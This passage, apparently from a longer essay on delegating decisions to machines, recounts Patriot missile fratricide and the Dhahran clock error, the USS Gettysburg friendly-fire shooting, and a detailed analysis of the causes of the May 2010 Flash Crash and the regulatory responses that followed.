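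The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted protected corridors for returning aircraft and better links between air-defence units, because a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The military IFF system had performed badly in many training exercises, and the board, puzzled that nobody had fixed it, asked for it to be repaired.

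### The clock at Dhahran

In an earlier war, a Patriot battery failed to fire at an Iraqi Scud heading for the area it was protecting. The Scud hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991, killing 28 soldiers. The attack also wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer measured time.

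The computer's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second. To calculate a missile's movement, the computer converted this count to seconds by multiplying it by one tenth. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact form in decimals. The computer stored numbers in 24 bits and cut off the remaining digits, so it lost about 0.000000095 seconds for each tenth of a second it counted.

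There are ten ticks in a second and 360,000 seconds in 100 hours, so after 100 hours the error was

*0.000000095 × 10 × 360,000 ≈ 0.34 seconds*

A third of a second matters because of how Patriot tracked its targets. When the radar found something that might be a Scud, the computer predicted where it would be at the next look, and then examined only a window around that point, called the range gate. An object inside the gate confirmed the track, and the computer ignored everything outside it. Because the prediction multiplied the target's speed by time, an error in time became an error in distance. GAO calculated how far the gate moved:

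| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The last line implies a target moving at about 2,000 metres per second. At the Scud speed that GAO gives elsewhere, 3,750 miles per hour, the shift would be closer to 575 metres. The difference doesn't matter in practice, because a shift of about 137 metres was enough for Patriot to lose the target. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

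The timing errors probably didn't cancel out because programmers had put a more accurate conversion into some parts of the software and left the old one in others. The computer needed only the interval between two radar looks, so if it had used the same conversion for both, the two times would have been slow by almost the same amount and the interval would have been nearly correct.

The designers had expected Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft, staying in one place for only a few hours at a time, and had not planned for it to run for days. Israel, which recorded data from its own Patriots, warned the Americans on 11 February that the gate had moved by 20 per cent after eight hours. American commanders had decided not to attach recorders to theirs because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

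The Army confirmed the problem and released corrected software on 16 February. It did not use the Israeli figures to calculate when the system would fail, although the calculation was simple. A 20 per cent shift after 8 hours meant a 50 per cent shift, the point of failure, after 20 hours. On 21 February the Army warned Patriot users about "very long run times" without saying how long. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

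### The USS *Gettysburg*

A more recent case involved both bad data and a human decision to fire. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, were attacking the American carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts in the Red Sea with drones and missiles. The cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, which also uses Aegis, mistook jets returning to the carrier for incoming cruise missiles and fired at two of them within about a minute.

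The first missile destroyed an F/A-18, whose crew ejected and survived. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18. The ship had targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Somebody radioed, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire.

The crew had much worse information than the crew of the *Vincennes*. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes repeated faults in IFF and in Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was having problems too. The sailors on watch did not know that IFF wasn't working, so they took the missing replies as evidence that the jets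 weren't friendly. Many of them thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

Investigators still blamed people, calling the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent" given everything he could have known. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shooting to too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning colleagues willing to challenge a mistake. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shooting with the carrier group. The Navy removed the captain from command in January 2025. It also found the IFF fault on other ships and has spent more than $55 million correcting problems in Aegis.

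### Could a person have prevented these deaths?

A person had the final say over whether to fire on Flight 655, and the ship still shot it down. An automatic system might have done better, since the rule that labelled fast, high-flying contacts as enemies would not have applied to an aircraft at 13,500 feet and 383 knots. This is uncertain because the military blacked out some of the ship's other rules in the released report, and somebody could easily have programmed the instruction about flights from Iran into the computer.

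A veto would have helped in the Tornado's case only if the Patriot crew had reason to doubt the computer. Richard Danzig argues in Breaking Defense that people who get all their information from a machine are not really an independent check on it. The crew could not see the aircraft. They had the computer's label and the missing IFF reply, which seemed to support each other but were both misleading. A link to another radar, or better training in what the software tended to get wrong, could have given them something to check the label against.

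At Dhahran the crew had nothing to veto, because the computer never showed them a target. They could have prevented the failure by restarting the system, but they didn't know that they needed to. The Army's Patriot office in Alabama had the relevant information two weeks before the attack, and people could have intervened then by following up a warning about a growing numerical error.

There is also a strong case for automation, because ballistic and cruise missiles would hit far more often if crews had to track them and aim by hand. A Scud travels about a mile every second, too fast for anyone to aim an interceptor at it manually. In January 2024 the destroyer USS *Gravely* used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile and was only a few seconds from impact.

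However, this is a reason to automate tracking and aiming, but not always the decision to fire. Phalanx usually has to fire before anyone could discuss it. Rogers had about four minutes after learning of the approaching aircraft, which was a harmless airliner mistaken for a fighter. When there is time for a second look, firing automatically gives up a chance to catch mistakes, provided the crew has useful information to check.

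Patriot may have saved considerably more lives in 2003 than the three it took. The Defense Science Board counted eight of Patriot's nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable one, and none of the nine missiles killed anyone or did any damage. The single Scud at Dhahran had killed 28 people, but it hit a full barracks, which most missiles don't. The board called the system's missile defence "a substantial success" in the same report that asked for more human control.

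## What happened in the markets on 6 May 2010?

A single crew operates a Patriot battery, but American markets in 2010 ran on a very large number of trading programs that belonged to competing firms, and nobody supervised them all. On the afternoon of Thursday 6 May, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell as low as 995 points (9 per cent) below the previous day's close. About half of that fall took less than ten minutes. The Dow then recovered most of the loss and closed down 348 points.

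The main account of the afternoon is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares. American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, over his part in the crash. Researchers still dispute the causes, but the sequence of events is fairly well established.

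### Order books, market makers and futures

An exchange keeps an *order book* for everything it trades, which lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. Suppose the book for a share holds offers to buy 100 shares at $20.00, 200 at $19.95 and 300 at $19.50. Somebody then sends a *market order* to sell 600 shares, accepting whatever price is available. They get $20.00 a share for the first 100, $19.95 for the next 200 and $19.50 for the rest. The price has dropped by 2.5 per cent although nothing has happened to the company. A market is *liquid* if people can trade at once without moving the price much, which depends on how many offers are waiting near the current price.

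*Market makers* supply many of those offers. They post a price at which they will buy and a slightly higher one at which they will sell, and they earn the difference. A market maker that buys shares wants to resell them soon, before the price can fall. It can cover a gap of seconds or minutes between a seller and a buyer, but somebody else still has to buy the shares. By 2010 *high-frequency traders* did much of this work. These are firms whose programs trade very often, hold positions briefly and end the day with small positions or none.

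A *futures contract* is an agreement to trade something later at a price set now. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, and trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Each contract is worth $50 times the index, which came to about $55,000 that afternoon. An investor who owns many shares and fears a fall can sell E-minis as insurance, which is much quicker than selling the shares one by one. In New York, investors could also trade SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the S&P 500 and itself trades like a share.

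Since the E-mini and SPY follow the same index, their prices should move together. When the E-mini gets cheaper than SPY, *arbitrageurs* buy the E-mini, sell SPY or the shares inside it, and keep the difference. This brings the prices back into line, but it also spreads heavy selling from Chicago to New York almost immediately. Chicago was the larger market. At the peak, E-mini trading was worth nearly eight times as much as SPY trading, according to *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) by CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange.

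### From the trading floor to programs

For most of the twentieth century, each share on the New York Stock Exchange had a *specialist*, a floor trader who matched orders and had a duty to keep the market "fair and orderly", if necessary by buying with their firm's own money. Electronic exchanges took most of the trading in these shares within a few years. The New York exchange handled nearly 80 per cent of trading in the shares it listed in January 2005, and about 25 per cent by late 2009. The average time to complete a small order there fell from about ten seconds to less than one. The E-mini had traded electronically since its launch in 1997.

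By 2010, electronic firms trading with their own money had become the dominant suppliers of liquidity in American shares, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun*, an article in the trade publication WatersTechnology, drew its main lesson from the absence of specialists as "a market of last resort". A specialist would probably have noticed that a large company's shares were trading for a cent, though specialists were little protection against a general panic, since the Dow fell by more than 22 per cent on 19 October 1987 while they were on duty.

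### A nervous morning

Investors were already worried that Greece would fail to repay its debts. The European Central Bank began a press conference at 8:30 a.m. New York time but did not address the possibility of buying Greek government bonds. The annual cost of insuring Greek debt against default rose that day from about 8.4 to 9.4 per cent of the sum insured. The euro started to fall sharply soon after 1 p.m., and by 2:30 the Dow was down about 2.5 per cent.

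Liquidity was also falling. Offers to buy E-minis dropped from nearly $6 billion early in the day to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m., so a sale of any given size would push the price down further than it would have in the morning. The New York exchange switched a stock from automated trading to a slower manual auction if its price moved too far, and it did this for more than 200 stocks between 2:00 and 2:30. The regulators still described the day's fall up to about 2:40 as significant but "not extraordinary".

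### The order to sell 75,000 contracts

At 2:32 p.m. a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as insurance for shares it already owned. The regulators did not name the company, but officials told the New York Times that it was Waddell & Reed, of Kansas. A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), preserves the Times article. Barclays Capital had supplied the program, but Waddell & Reed chose the settings. The company said it had been worried that the European crisis might spread to the United States.

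People made all the decisions up to this point. They decided to sell, and how much to sell. They could have hired a broker to find buyers or manage the sale, or had somebody enter the orders by hand, but they chose to use a program. They also chose its rule, which was to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume "without regard to price or time".

This choice had some logic, because a busy market can usually absorb more orders. A program that follows volume sells quickly when there is a lot of trading and slowly when there is little. The rule works as long as volume is a good measure of how many people want to buy, but the program had no second test in case it wasn't. If the company had set the program to stop when the price fell by, say, 2 per cent, it would have stopped well before the worst of the crash.

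Within the previous twelve months, the company had made a sale at least as large using a mixture of manual trading and several programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, while the whole order on 6 May took about 20 minutes. Officials could only speculate about why the company was in such a hurry. One suggestion was that it was already late in the trading day.

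From 2:32 until the program finished at about 2:51, the company's staff were on the loop. Anyone with a screen could see the price falling, and the staff could presumably have cancelled the rest of the order at any time, but nobody did.

### Volume without new buyers

At first the program easily found buyers, including long-term investors, arbitrageurs and high-frequency traders. The high-frequency traders built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, which was close to their limit, because as a group they rarely held more than three or four thousand. Their holding was less than a tenth of the roughly 35,000 contracts the program would sell by 2:45.

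Between 2:41 and the end of 2:44, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of their contracts, competing with the fund company for the remaining buyers. They also traded nearly 140,000 contracts in those four minutes, many of them with one another. The E-mini fell by 3 per cent, and arbitrage took SPY down by about the same amount.

This trading distorted the measurement that the selling program relied on. Suppose one firm sells a contract to a second, which sells it to a third, which sells it back to the first. Volume has gone up by three, but nobody outside the group has bought anything. The program's rule was

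*contracts to sell per minute = 0.09 × contracts traded in the previous minute*

If the market trades 50,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells 4,500 in the next. If firms passing contracts to one another raise the volume to 150,000, the program sells 13,500, even though no new buyer has arrived. The figure of 50,000 is realistic, because selling 75,000 contracts in 19 minutes at 9 per cent of volume implies that the market traded about 44,000 contracts per minute.

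The program's own sales counted as volume too, so they could cause it to sell more. How much more depended on the other traders. If buyers kept what they bought, 1,000 extra sales would add only 90 to the next minute's selling and about 8 to the minute after that. If each contract changed hands six times within the minute, the 1,000 sales would add 540. The selling would grow without limit only if each contract changed hands more than eleven times a minute, since 9 per cent of eleven is about one. The rule was therefore reckless in a thin market, but the selling could not have kept growing without a great deal of rapid trading by other firms.

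Trading was fastest in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 p.m., when high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. The E-mini dropped another 1.7 per cent, to 1,056. The remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 per cent of the morning's total. At 4,500 contracts a minute, the fund company's program could have filled them all in 14 seconds.

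Programs made these trades, following limits that people at each firm had set. Those people could have switched the programs off, but the 14-second burst was almost over by the time anyone could have noticed it. It was reasonable for any one firm to get rid of contracts it didn't want. The trouble came from several reasonable rules running at once, as with the two booksellers' pricing programs.

Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers as a group sold over 80,000 more contracts than they bought, and the fund company's program accounted for less than half of this. Long-term buyers took only about 50,000. Gary Gensler, the CFTC's chairman, similarly said in Euromoney's *Securities trading* that the large order could be absorbed only if it found buyers willing to hold the contracts for a while. Another commissioner, Chilton (2010), said in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

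### Five seconds in Chicago

At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds under a rule about *stop-loss orders*, which become orders to sell when the price falls to a certain level. Investors use them to limit their losses, but one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The exchange's system paused trading whenever the latest price would have started a chain of these orders and moved the E-mini outside a preset range of six index points in either direction. It had done this several times during the 2008 financial crisis.

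People at the exchange had made the decision to pause the market in advance, when they chose the range and how long the pause would last. That afternoon, the pause took effect without anyone deciding on it or having to approve it. This was also a delegated decision, and probably the most useful one of the day.

The five-second pause left people little time to think, but it was long enough for new orders to arrive. Selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then climbed, reaching 1,096 by 2:50 and 1,118 by 2:53. The turn coincided with the pause almost to the second, which is some evidence that the pause caused it. One case doesn't prove this, since bargain hunters might have bought anyway after a fall of more than 5 per cent in under five minutes.

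The crash did not trigger a market-wide halt. Under the rules at the time, a 10 per cent fall in the Dow stopped all share trading only if it happened before 2:30 p.m.

The fund company's program kept selling during the recovery, and sped up. It had sold about 2,700 contracts a minute before the pause, but sold the remaining 40,000 at roughly 7,000 a minute afterwards, while the price was rising. Its rule used data from the whole previous minute, so much of its response to the burst at 2:45:13 must have come after the pause, when there were buyers again.

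### Market makers switch off

The worst was still to come in New York. At about 2:45 p.m. many market makers' share-trading programs paused automatically because prices had moved beyond preset limits. Firms had built in these pauses to put people back in charge, so that traders could work out what was happening before they let the programs continue.

The traders then had to decide whether to switch the programs back on, and they had several reasons not to. The prices might be wrong because of faulty data. Their firms might already be close to their limits for losses or risk, and their computers might not cope with the flood of orders. The exchanges might also cancel some trades later, so a firm that had bought shares cheaply and resold them could lose the purchase but still owe the shares to its buyer. Finally, almost everything was falling at once, and some traders feared there had been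 a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about.

Some firms kept trading but offered worse prices or smaller amounts, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others tried to trade by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could keep up with only some of the stocks they usually traded. Firms that normally filled small investors' orders themselves began sending most of those orders to the public exchanges, adding to the competition for the few offers that remained.

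Each firm was being cautious when it switched off, but this harmed the market as a whole. When a market maker stops buying, other people's orders to sell are filled at lower prices. The pause in Chicago had stopped buyers and sellers together, whereas the firms' own pauses mostly removed buyers while orders to sell kept arriving.

The withdrawal wasn't universal. In their preliminary findings, the CFTC and SEC reported that the ten largest suppliers of liquidity on each exchange, taken together, seemed to have supplied more shares as volume jumped at about 2:40. But the data didn't include the prices they offered, and the totals could hide firms that had left.

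Between 2:30 and 3:00, around 1,000 stocks on the New York Stock Exchange went into slower auctions, but traders could still send their orders to other exchanges. Some critics thought this removed buyers from the market, while others thought the auctions gave buyers time to arrive. None of the trades that the industry later cancelled took place on the exchange itself. However, about 83 per cent of the securities with cancelled trades didn't trade there at all, so the auctions can't directly explain most of the damage or most of the recovery.

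### Shares for a cent

Some market makers had to post prices at all times. When they did not want to trade, they, or the exchanges on their behalf, posted *stub quotes*, such as an offer to buy at one cent or to sell at $100,000. Nobody expected these offers to be filled. But a market order can be filled at any price, so once the real offers were gone, the exchanges' computers matched market orders with the stub quotes.

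Shares in Accenture, a large consulting firm, traded for a cent. Procter & Gamble fell 36 per cent between 2:40 and 2:47 p.m., to $39.37. More than 7,000 trades that afternoon were at five cents or less. Most of the extreme trades came after the E-mini had started to recover.

Many of the orders were stop-loss orders from small investors. Each investor had chosen a price at which to sell, perhaps months earlier, and a program sent the order when the price fell to that level. Investors could also have set a minimum price, but once an order had gone out they had practically no time to cancel it. The exchanges could have programmed their computers to reject absurd prices but had not done so.

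About 70 per cent of the trades against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50 were short sales, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back for less. A short sale at one cent makes no sense, because the price can hardly go lower. It seems very likely that nobody looked at the price before those orders went through.

Exchange-traded funds such as SPY, which hold a collection of assets and trade as shares, were affected most. The exchanges later cancelled trades in 227 of the 838 funds, compared with 99 of the roughly 7,000 other securities. One possible reason is that a fund's market maker protects itself by trading the shares the fund holds, which is difficult when their prices are moving erratically.

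Over 98 per cent of the roughly two billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price. Buyers returned as people checked their data and switched their programs back on, and by about 3:00 most prices were back at sensible levels.

### The cancelled trades

After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel trades made at prices 60 per cent or more away from the 2:40 price. They cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities. The shares involved would have been worth about $212 million at their 2:40 prices.

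This time people made the decision knowing the facts and without time pressure. They had to set a cutoff, and they chose an unusually high one. For an isolated error in one or two securities, exchanges typically cancelled trades that were 10 to 20 per cent away from the proper price. Under the 60 per cent rule, an investor who sold at 61 per cent below the 2:40 price got the shares back, but one who sold at 59 per cent below did not.

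The regulators' preliminary figures show about 87,000 trades at prices between 10 and 60 per cent below the 2:40 level, and almost all of these stood. The sellers received roughly $110 million to $210 million less than they would have at 2:40.

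## What caused the Flash Crash?

Regulators took nearly five months to explain the crash, which lasted about half an hour. *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (2010) announced the final report on 1 October. Their staffs had published a preliminary report twelve days after the crash, but it contained six working hypotheses and no firm cause. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) summed it up as the market having hit "a liquidity air-pocket".

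The amount of data was one reason for the delay. According to Euromoney, the SEC gathered records of more than 19 billion shares traded that day, plus the best prices on each exchange for over 7,800 securities in every millisecond. A trading day of six and a half hours has 23.4 million milliseconds. Investigators also had to establish the order of events across markets, since a fall in New York can't have caused an earlier one in Chicago. But shares and futures had different regulators with separate records. Even the detailed futures records timed each trade only to the nearest second, and the E-mini fell from 1,062 to 1,056 in the last second before the Chicago exchange's pause.

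Many people had decided what caused the crash long before October. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010), an early draft of the most detailed study of E-mini trading that day, cites a June survey of American financial advisers. Over 80 per cent of those who responded mainly blamed "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading".

### One large sale

The final report by the SEC and the CFTC instead put the most weight on Waddell & Reed's sale of 75,000 E-minis. CME Group (2010), the owner of the Chicago exchange, defended the sale as legitimate and gave figures to show how small it was:

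- The order made up 1.3 per cent of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day.
- It made up less than 9 per cent of trading while the program was running.
- The program sold more than half of the contracts while the price was rising.
- In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, it accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales.

CME Group had an interest in the matter because the crash began on its exchange, but these figures are consistent with the official report. The 1.3 per cent figure is the least useful, because so much of the volume came from firms passing contracts to one another. It is more useful to compare the program's sales with how many contracts other traders were willing to hold. In the final version of the E-mini study, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) calculate that high-frequency traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts. The program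 had sold about 35,000 by the time the price reached its low.

The figure for the steepest minutes is harder to dismiss. If trading doubles in a minute, a program that sells 9 per cent of the *previous* minute's volume makes only 4.5 per cent of the current minute's sales. So the program's sales were probably lagging behind total trading just when the price was dropping fastest. This weakens one popular version of the official account, in which rapid trading between firms made the program sell faster and so drove the price to its low. Albert Kyle, one of the economists behind the E-mini study, argues in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that the surge in volume did speed up the sale and probably increased its effect on the price. He is surely right about the sale as a whole, but much of the speeding up came after the price had started to recover.

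Nanex, a firm that sells market data, went further than CME Group and argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them, in which case it wouldn't have pushed the price down directly. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the program's trading and found that this was wrong, because half of its orders were market orders.

### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had an audit trail of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts of the buyer and the seller. More than 15,000 accounts traded in those four days. The E-mini has no official market makers, so the economists sorted accounts by their behaviour. An account counted as an intermediary if, over the three days before the crash,

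- it traded at least 10 contracts on at least one day,
- its position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5 per cent of its trading volume, and
- its position during the day typically stayed within 0.5 per cent of its volume from where it ended up.

The economists classed the 16 intermediaries with the most trades as high-frequency traders and the rest, about 189 on an average day, as market makers. Sorting the accounts using only the earlier days was sensible, because a firm that panicked and built up a large position on 6 May might otherwise have dropped out of the group they wanted to study.

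The high-frequency traders took part in about 34 per cent of trading on 3–5 May and 29 per cent on 6 May. Over the four days, they never held more than roughly 4,000 contracts as a group, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. During the fall, long-term investors who were selling sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, which is more than eight times the most the high-frequency traders held. The 2010 draft concluded that the high-frequency traders could not have prevented the fall "without dramatically altering their trading strategies".

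To find out whether the group had changed its strategies for the worse, the economists estimated how its holdings changed each second, given what it already held and how the price had moved in that second and the previous 20. They then tested whether this relationship was different in the period from 2:32 p.m., when the large sale began, until the pause at 2:45:28. Only one of the price terms differed detectably, which is about what chance would produce with more than 20 terms in the equation. The market makers' pattern, however, did change.

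The economists pooled the 16 accounts, so one firm could have behaved very strangely without it showing in the total. The finding applies only to the fall, since several terms changed during the recovery, and it doesn't show that the high-frequency traders were harmless.

### How normal trading can deepen a fall

A firm can trade the same way on a calm day and in a crash, but do much more damage in the crash. On a calm day, there are buyers for the contracts that high-frequency traders sell. On 6 May few buyers were left, and the price fell further as the high-frequency traders sold. Until after the pause, the market makers kept the contracts they had bought. According to the 2010 draft, they seem to have lost money in the crash, while the high-frequency traders had an even better day than usual.

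High-frequency traders were also unusually good at selling just before the price dropped. On 3–5 May they made 34 per cent of the sales in which the seller accepted a waiting offer to buy. They made 55 per cent of the last 100 such sales, counted in contracts, before the best offer disappeared. At the new, lower price their share was 15 per cent, and they were more often waiting to buy.

Suppose buyers are still offering to take 100 contracts at the best price, and a slower investor is about to sell some. A fast program sells to those buyers first, so the slower investor has to accept the next price down. In a balanced market, programs do this in both directions, and the extra upward and downward pressure roughly cancels out. When nearly everyone is selling, almost all of the extra pressure is downward. In a May 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues argue that this can feed on itself, because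 volatility empties the queue of offers sooner, so the fast programs act faster and volatility rises again.

The economists described the role of high-frequency traders differently over time. In 2010 they wrote that these traders "did not trigger" the crash, but that their responses "exacerbated market volatility". In 2014 they wrote that the traders "contributed to" the crash by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of everybody else. In the abstract of their 2017 paper, they said only that the traders' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. All three statements can be true, but someone who read only the last might think the study had cleared these firms. In a summary for the LSE's business blog, the economists said that high-frequency traders are not simply an electronic version of traditional market makers.

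### Did trading that morning give a warning?

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, examined why market makers withdrew. A market maker loses money when it trades with people who know more than it does, because they sell to it just before the price falls. Easley and colleagues call orders from these traders *toxic*. The market maker can't see what its customers know, but it can see whether most of them are trading in the same direction. If orders become too one-sided, it may stop trading to avoid further losses.

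Their measure of toxicity is VPIN, short for "volume-synchronized probability of informed trading". It divides trading into buckets that each hold the same number of contracts, however long they take to fill. For each bucket it takes the difference between purchases and sales, ignoring which is larger, and divides by the size of the bucket. VPIN is the average over the most recent buckets:

*VPIN = average of |buys − sells| ÷ bucket size*

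A trade counts as a "buy" if the buyer started it by accepting an offer to sell, and as a "sell" if the seller started it by accepting an offer to buy. A bucket of 10,000 contracts with 6,000 buys and 4,000 sells scores 0.2, and one with 1,000 buys and 9,000 sells scores 0.8. Easley and colleagues found that VPIN rose in the hours and days before the crash, and proposed a contract based on it to help market makers manage their risk. If they are right, people had much longer to react than the few minutes in which prices collapsed.

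Andersen and Bondarenko (2014), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, disagree. In their calculations, VPIN reached its record *after* the crash and was a poor predictor of short-term volatility. Much of the dispute is about how VPIN identifies buys and sells. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, propose estimating them from price changes instead of classifying each trade. If the price hasn't moved, the method counts half of the trades as buys. If the price has dropped by two standard deviations (an unusually large fall), it counts about 98 per cent as sells. A volatile market therefore gets a high score even if buyers and sellers were evenly matched.

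Volatile periods tend to continue for a while, so any number that rises with volatility will appear to predict more of it. Andersen and Bondarenko (2013), in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, controlled for current trading volume and volatility and found that VPIN added nothing to the forecast. Andersen and Bondarenko (2015), in *Assessing Measures of Toxic Order Flow and Early Warning Signals*, compared VPIN's method of classifying trades with accurate records of which side had started each trade. They found that the method did worse than a simple older rule, and that VPIN predicted volatility only because of its classification errors.

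In a 2012 comment, Easley and colleagues replied that they did not advocate the method their critics had tested. In a published rejoinder, *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014), they added that independent research, and even some of Andersen and Bondarenko's own results, showed that VPIN worked. The critics have the stronger argument about prediction, because a useful alarm has to provide more information than current prices and volume do. But market makers could still have withdrawn because they feared one-sided selling, even if VPIN measures that fear badly.

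### Did arbitrage stop working?

Arbitrage normally lets sellers in Chicago reach buyers in New York. In *A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen argue that this link may have broken down during the crash and the recovery. Sellers in Chicago would then have had only local buyers, and the price there would have had to fall further to attract enough of them.

This seems to conflict with the official account, in which arbitrage worked well enough to spread the fall to New York, though both could be right about different minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues found that a mixed group of traders, including arbitrageurs, bought most of the 34,000 contracts that long-term buyers did not. The most active traders in this group built up large holdings of E-minis, probably while selling in New York. Arbitrage is therefore unlikely to have broken down completely for the whole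 of the fall.

A partial breakdown of arbitrage is plausible. Arbitrage is only safe if a trader can complete both halves of the trade at prices close to those on the screen, and by 2:45 prices in New York were moving wildly. The breakdown could therefore have been a result of the crash as well as a cause. To show that it was a cause, researchers would need evidence that arbitrage failed before the price began its steepest fall, not just at about the same time.

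### Navinder Sarao's fake orders

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao at the request of the United States. He traded E-minis from his parents' house in Hounslow, in west London. American prosecutors charged him with 22 counts of fraud, market manipulation and *spoofing*, which means placing orders one intends to cancel before anyone can accept them.

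Prosecutors said Sarao used a program to place several large orders to sell at prices slightly above the market. Other traders saw what looked like a lot of people waiting to sell, and some lowered their own prices. The program kept moving the orders so that they would not be filled, and Sarao profited from real trades while the price was distorted. On 6 May the program allegedly ran for more than two hours. Its orders were worth roughly $170 million to $200 million, and at times they made up over a fifth of all the visible orders to sell E-minis. Sarao made about $879,000 that day.

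Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail, followed by a year of home confinement. Prosecutors had asked for leniency because he had helped them with other cases and because he is autistic. The plea meant that no court had to decide whether he had caused the crash. The spoofing count could not have covered the crash anyway, because Congress did not make spoofing a specific crime until July 2010, two months after it happened.

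The CFTC called his conduct one of the conditions that led to the crash, and that seems about right. An order book that looks full of sellers could well have discouraged buyers in an already nervous market. There are good reasons not to go further:

- At about $55,000 a contract, his orders came to fewer than 4,000 contracts, and hardly any of them traded. Long-term sellers sold over 80,000 more contracts than they bought.
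- He switched the program off at about 2:40 p.m., before the steepest part of the fall. Removing the orders should have made the market look less one-sided.
- He allegedly used the same method on many other days, when nothing similar happened.

The long delay in charging Sarao also shows a gap in the research. Kirilenko and colleagues' records contained only completed trades, so they left out the orders he cancelled, however much those orders influenced other traders.

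### A combination that nobody designed

Most of the proposed causes were also present on days without a crash, which is the strongest evidence against any single cause. Traders had sold at least 75,000 E-minis in a single day on two other occasions in the previous twelve months. High-frequency traders behaved much the same way on 3, 4 and 5 May as on 6 May, and Sarao had been spoofing since 2009. On 6 May, a large, fast sale with no price limit took place when the market was already short of buyers, and intermediary firms passed the contracts on instead of holding them.

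No firm had the information to foresee this. Other traders did not know the size of Waddell & Reed's order, because the exchange keeps orders anonymous. Waddell & Reed could not see how little the high-frequency traders were willing to hold. Each company could test its own program, but nobody could test how the programs would behave together. The 2014 draft describes the crash as a case of unrelated trading algorithms that "cascade into a systemic event".

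The large sale is still the best-supported trigger. The program's 35,000 contracts about equaled the gap between long-term selling and buying during the fall. Without them, the two sides might have roughly balanced, though this estimate is imperfect because some of the buyers came in only after the price had dropped. The sale was also probably the easiest factor to change, since Waddell & Reed could have set a price limit without knowing anything about other firms' programs.

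The evidence doesn't show how far prices would have fallen on such a bad day for the markets without the sale, or how much high-frequency traders added to the drop. It also doesn't explain why long-term buyers were so slow to buy when shares were suddenly cheap. The 2010 draft suggests that some could not tell a trading problem from real bad news, that others had already bought plenty earlier in the day, or that they could not hedge their purchases in other markets. Testing these ideas would require records from every market and every trader. But the CFTC closed academics' access to the futures data after the first results came out, so by 2014 the economists could not measure how much the fast programs had cost slower traders.

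## Did markets take control back after the crash?

American regulators started changing the rules within weeks of the crash, long before researchers worked out what caused it. They let programs keep trading but limited what the programs could do, rather than slowing the market down or requiring a person to approve every large order. Most of these limits are also automatic, because nobody could have intervened during the 14 seconds when firms traded E-minis fastest.

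### The new limits

At first, the exchanges paused trading in an individual stock only after its price had moved too far, so some bad trades had already happened. In April 2013 they began replacing these pauses with *limit up-limit down*, a system of price bands that blocks trades outside them. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) made the bands permanent.

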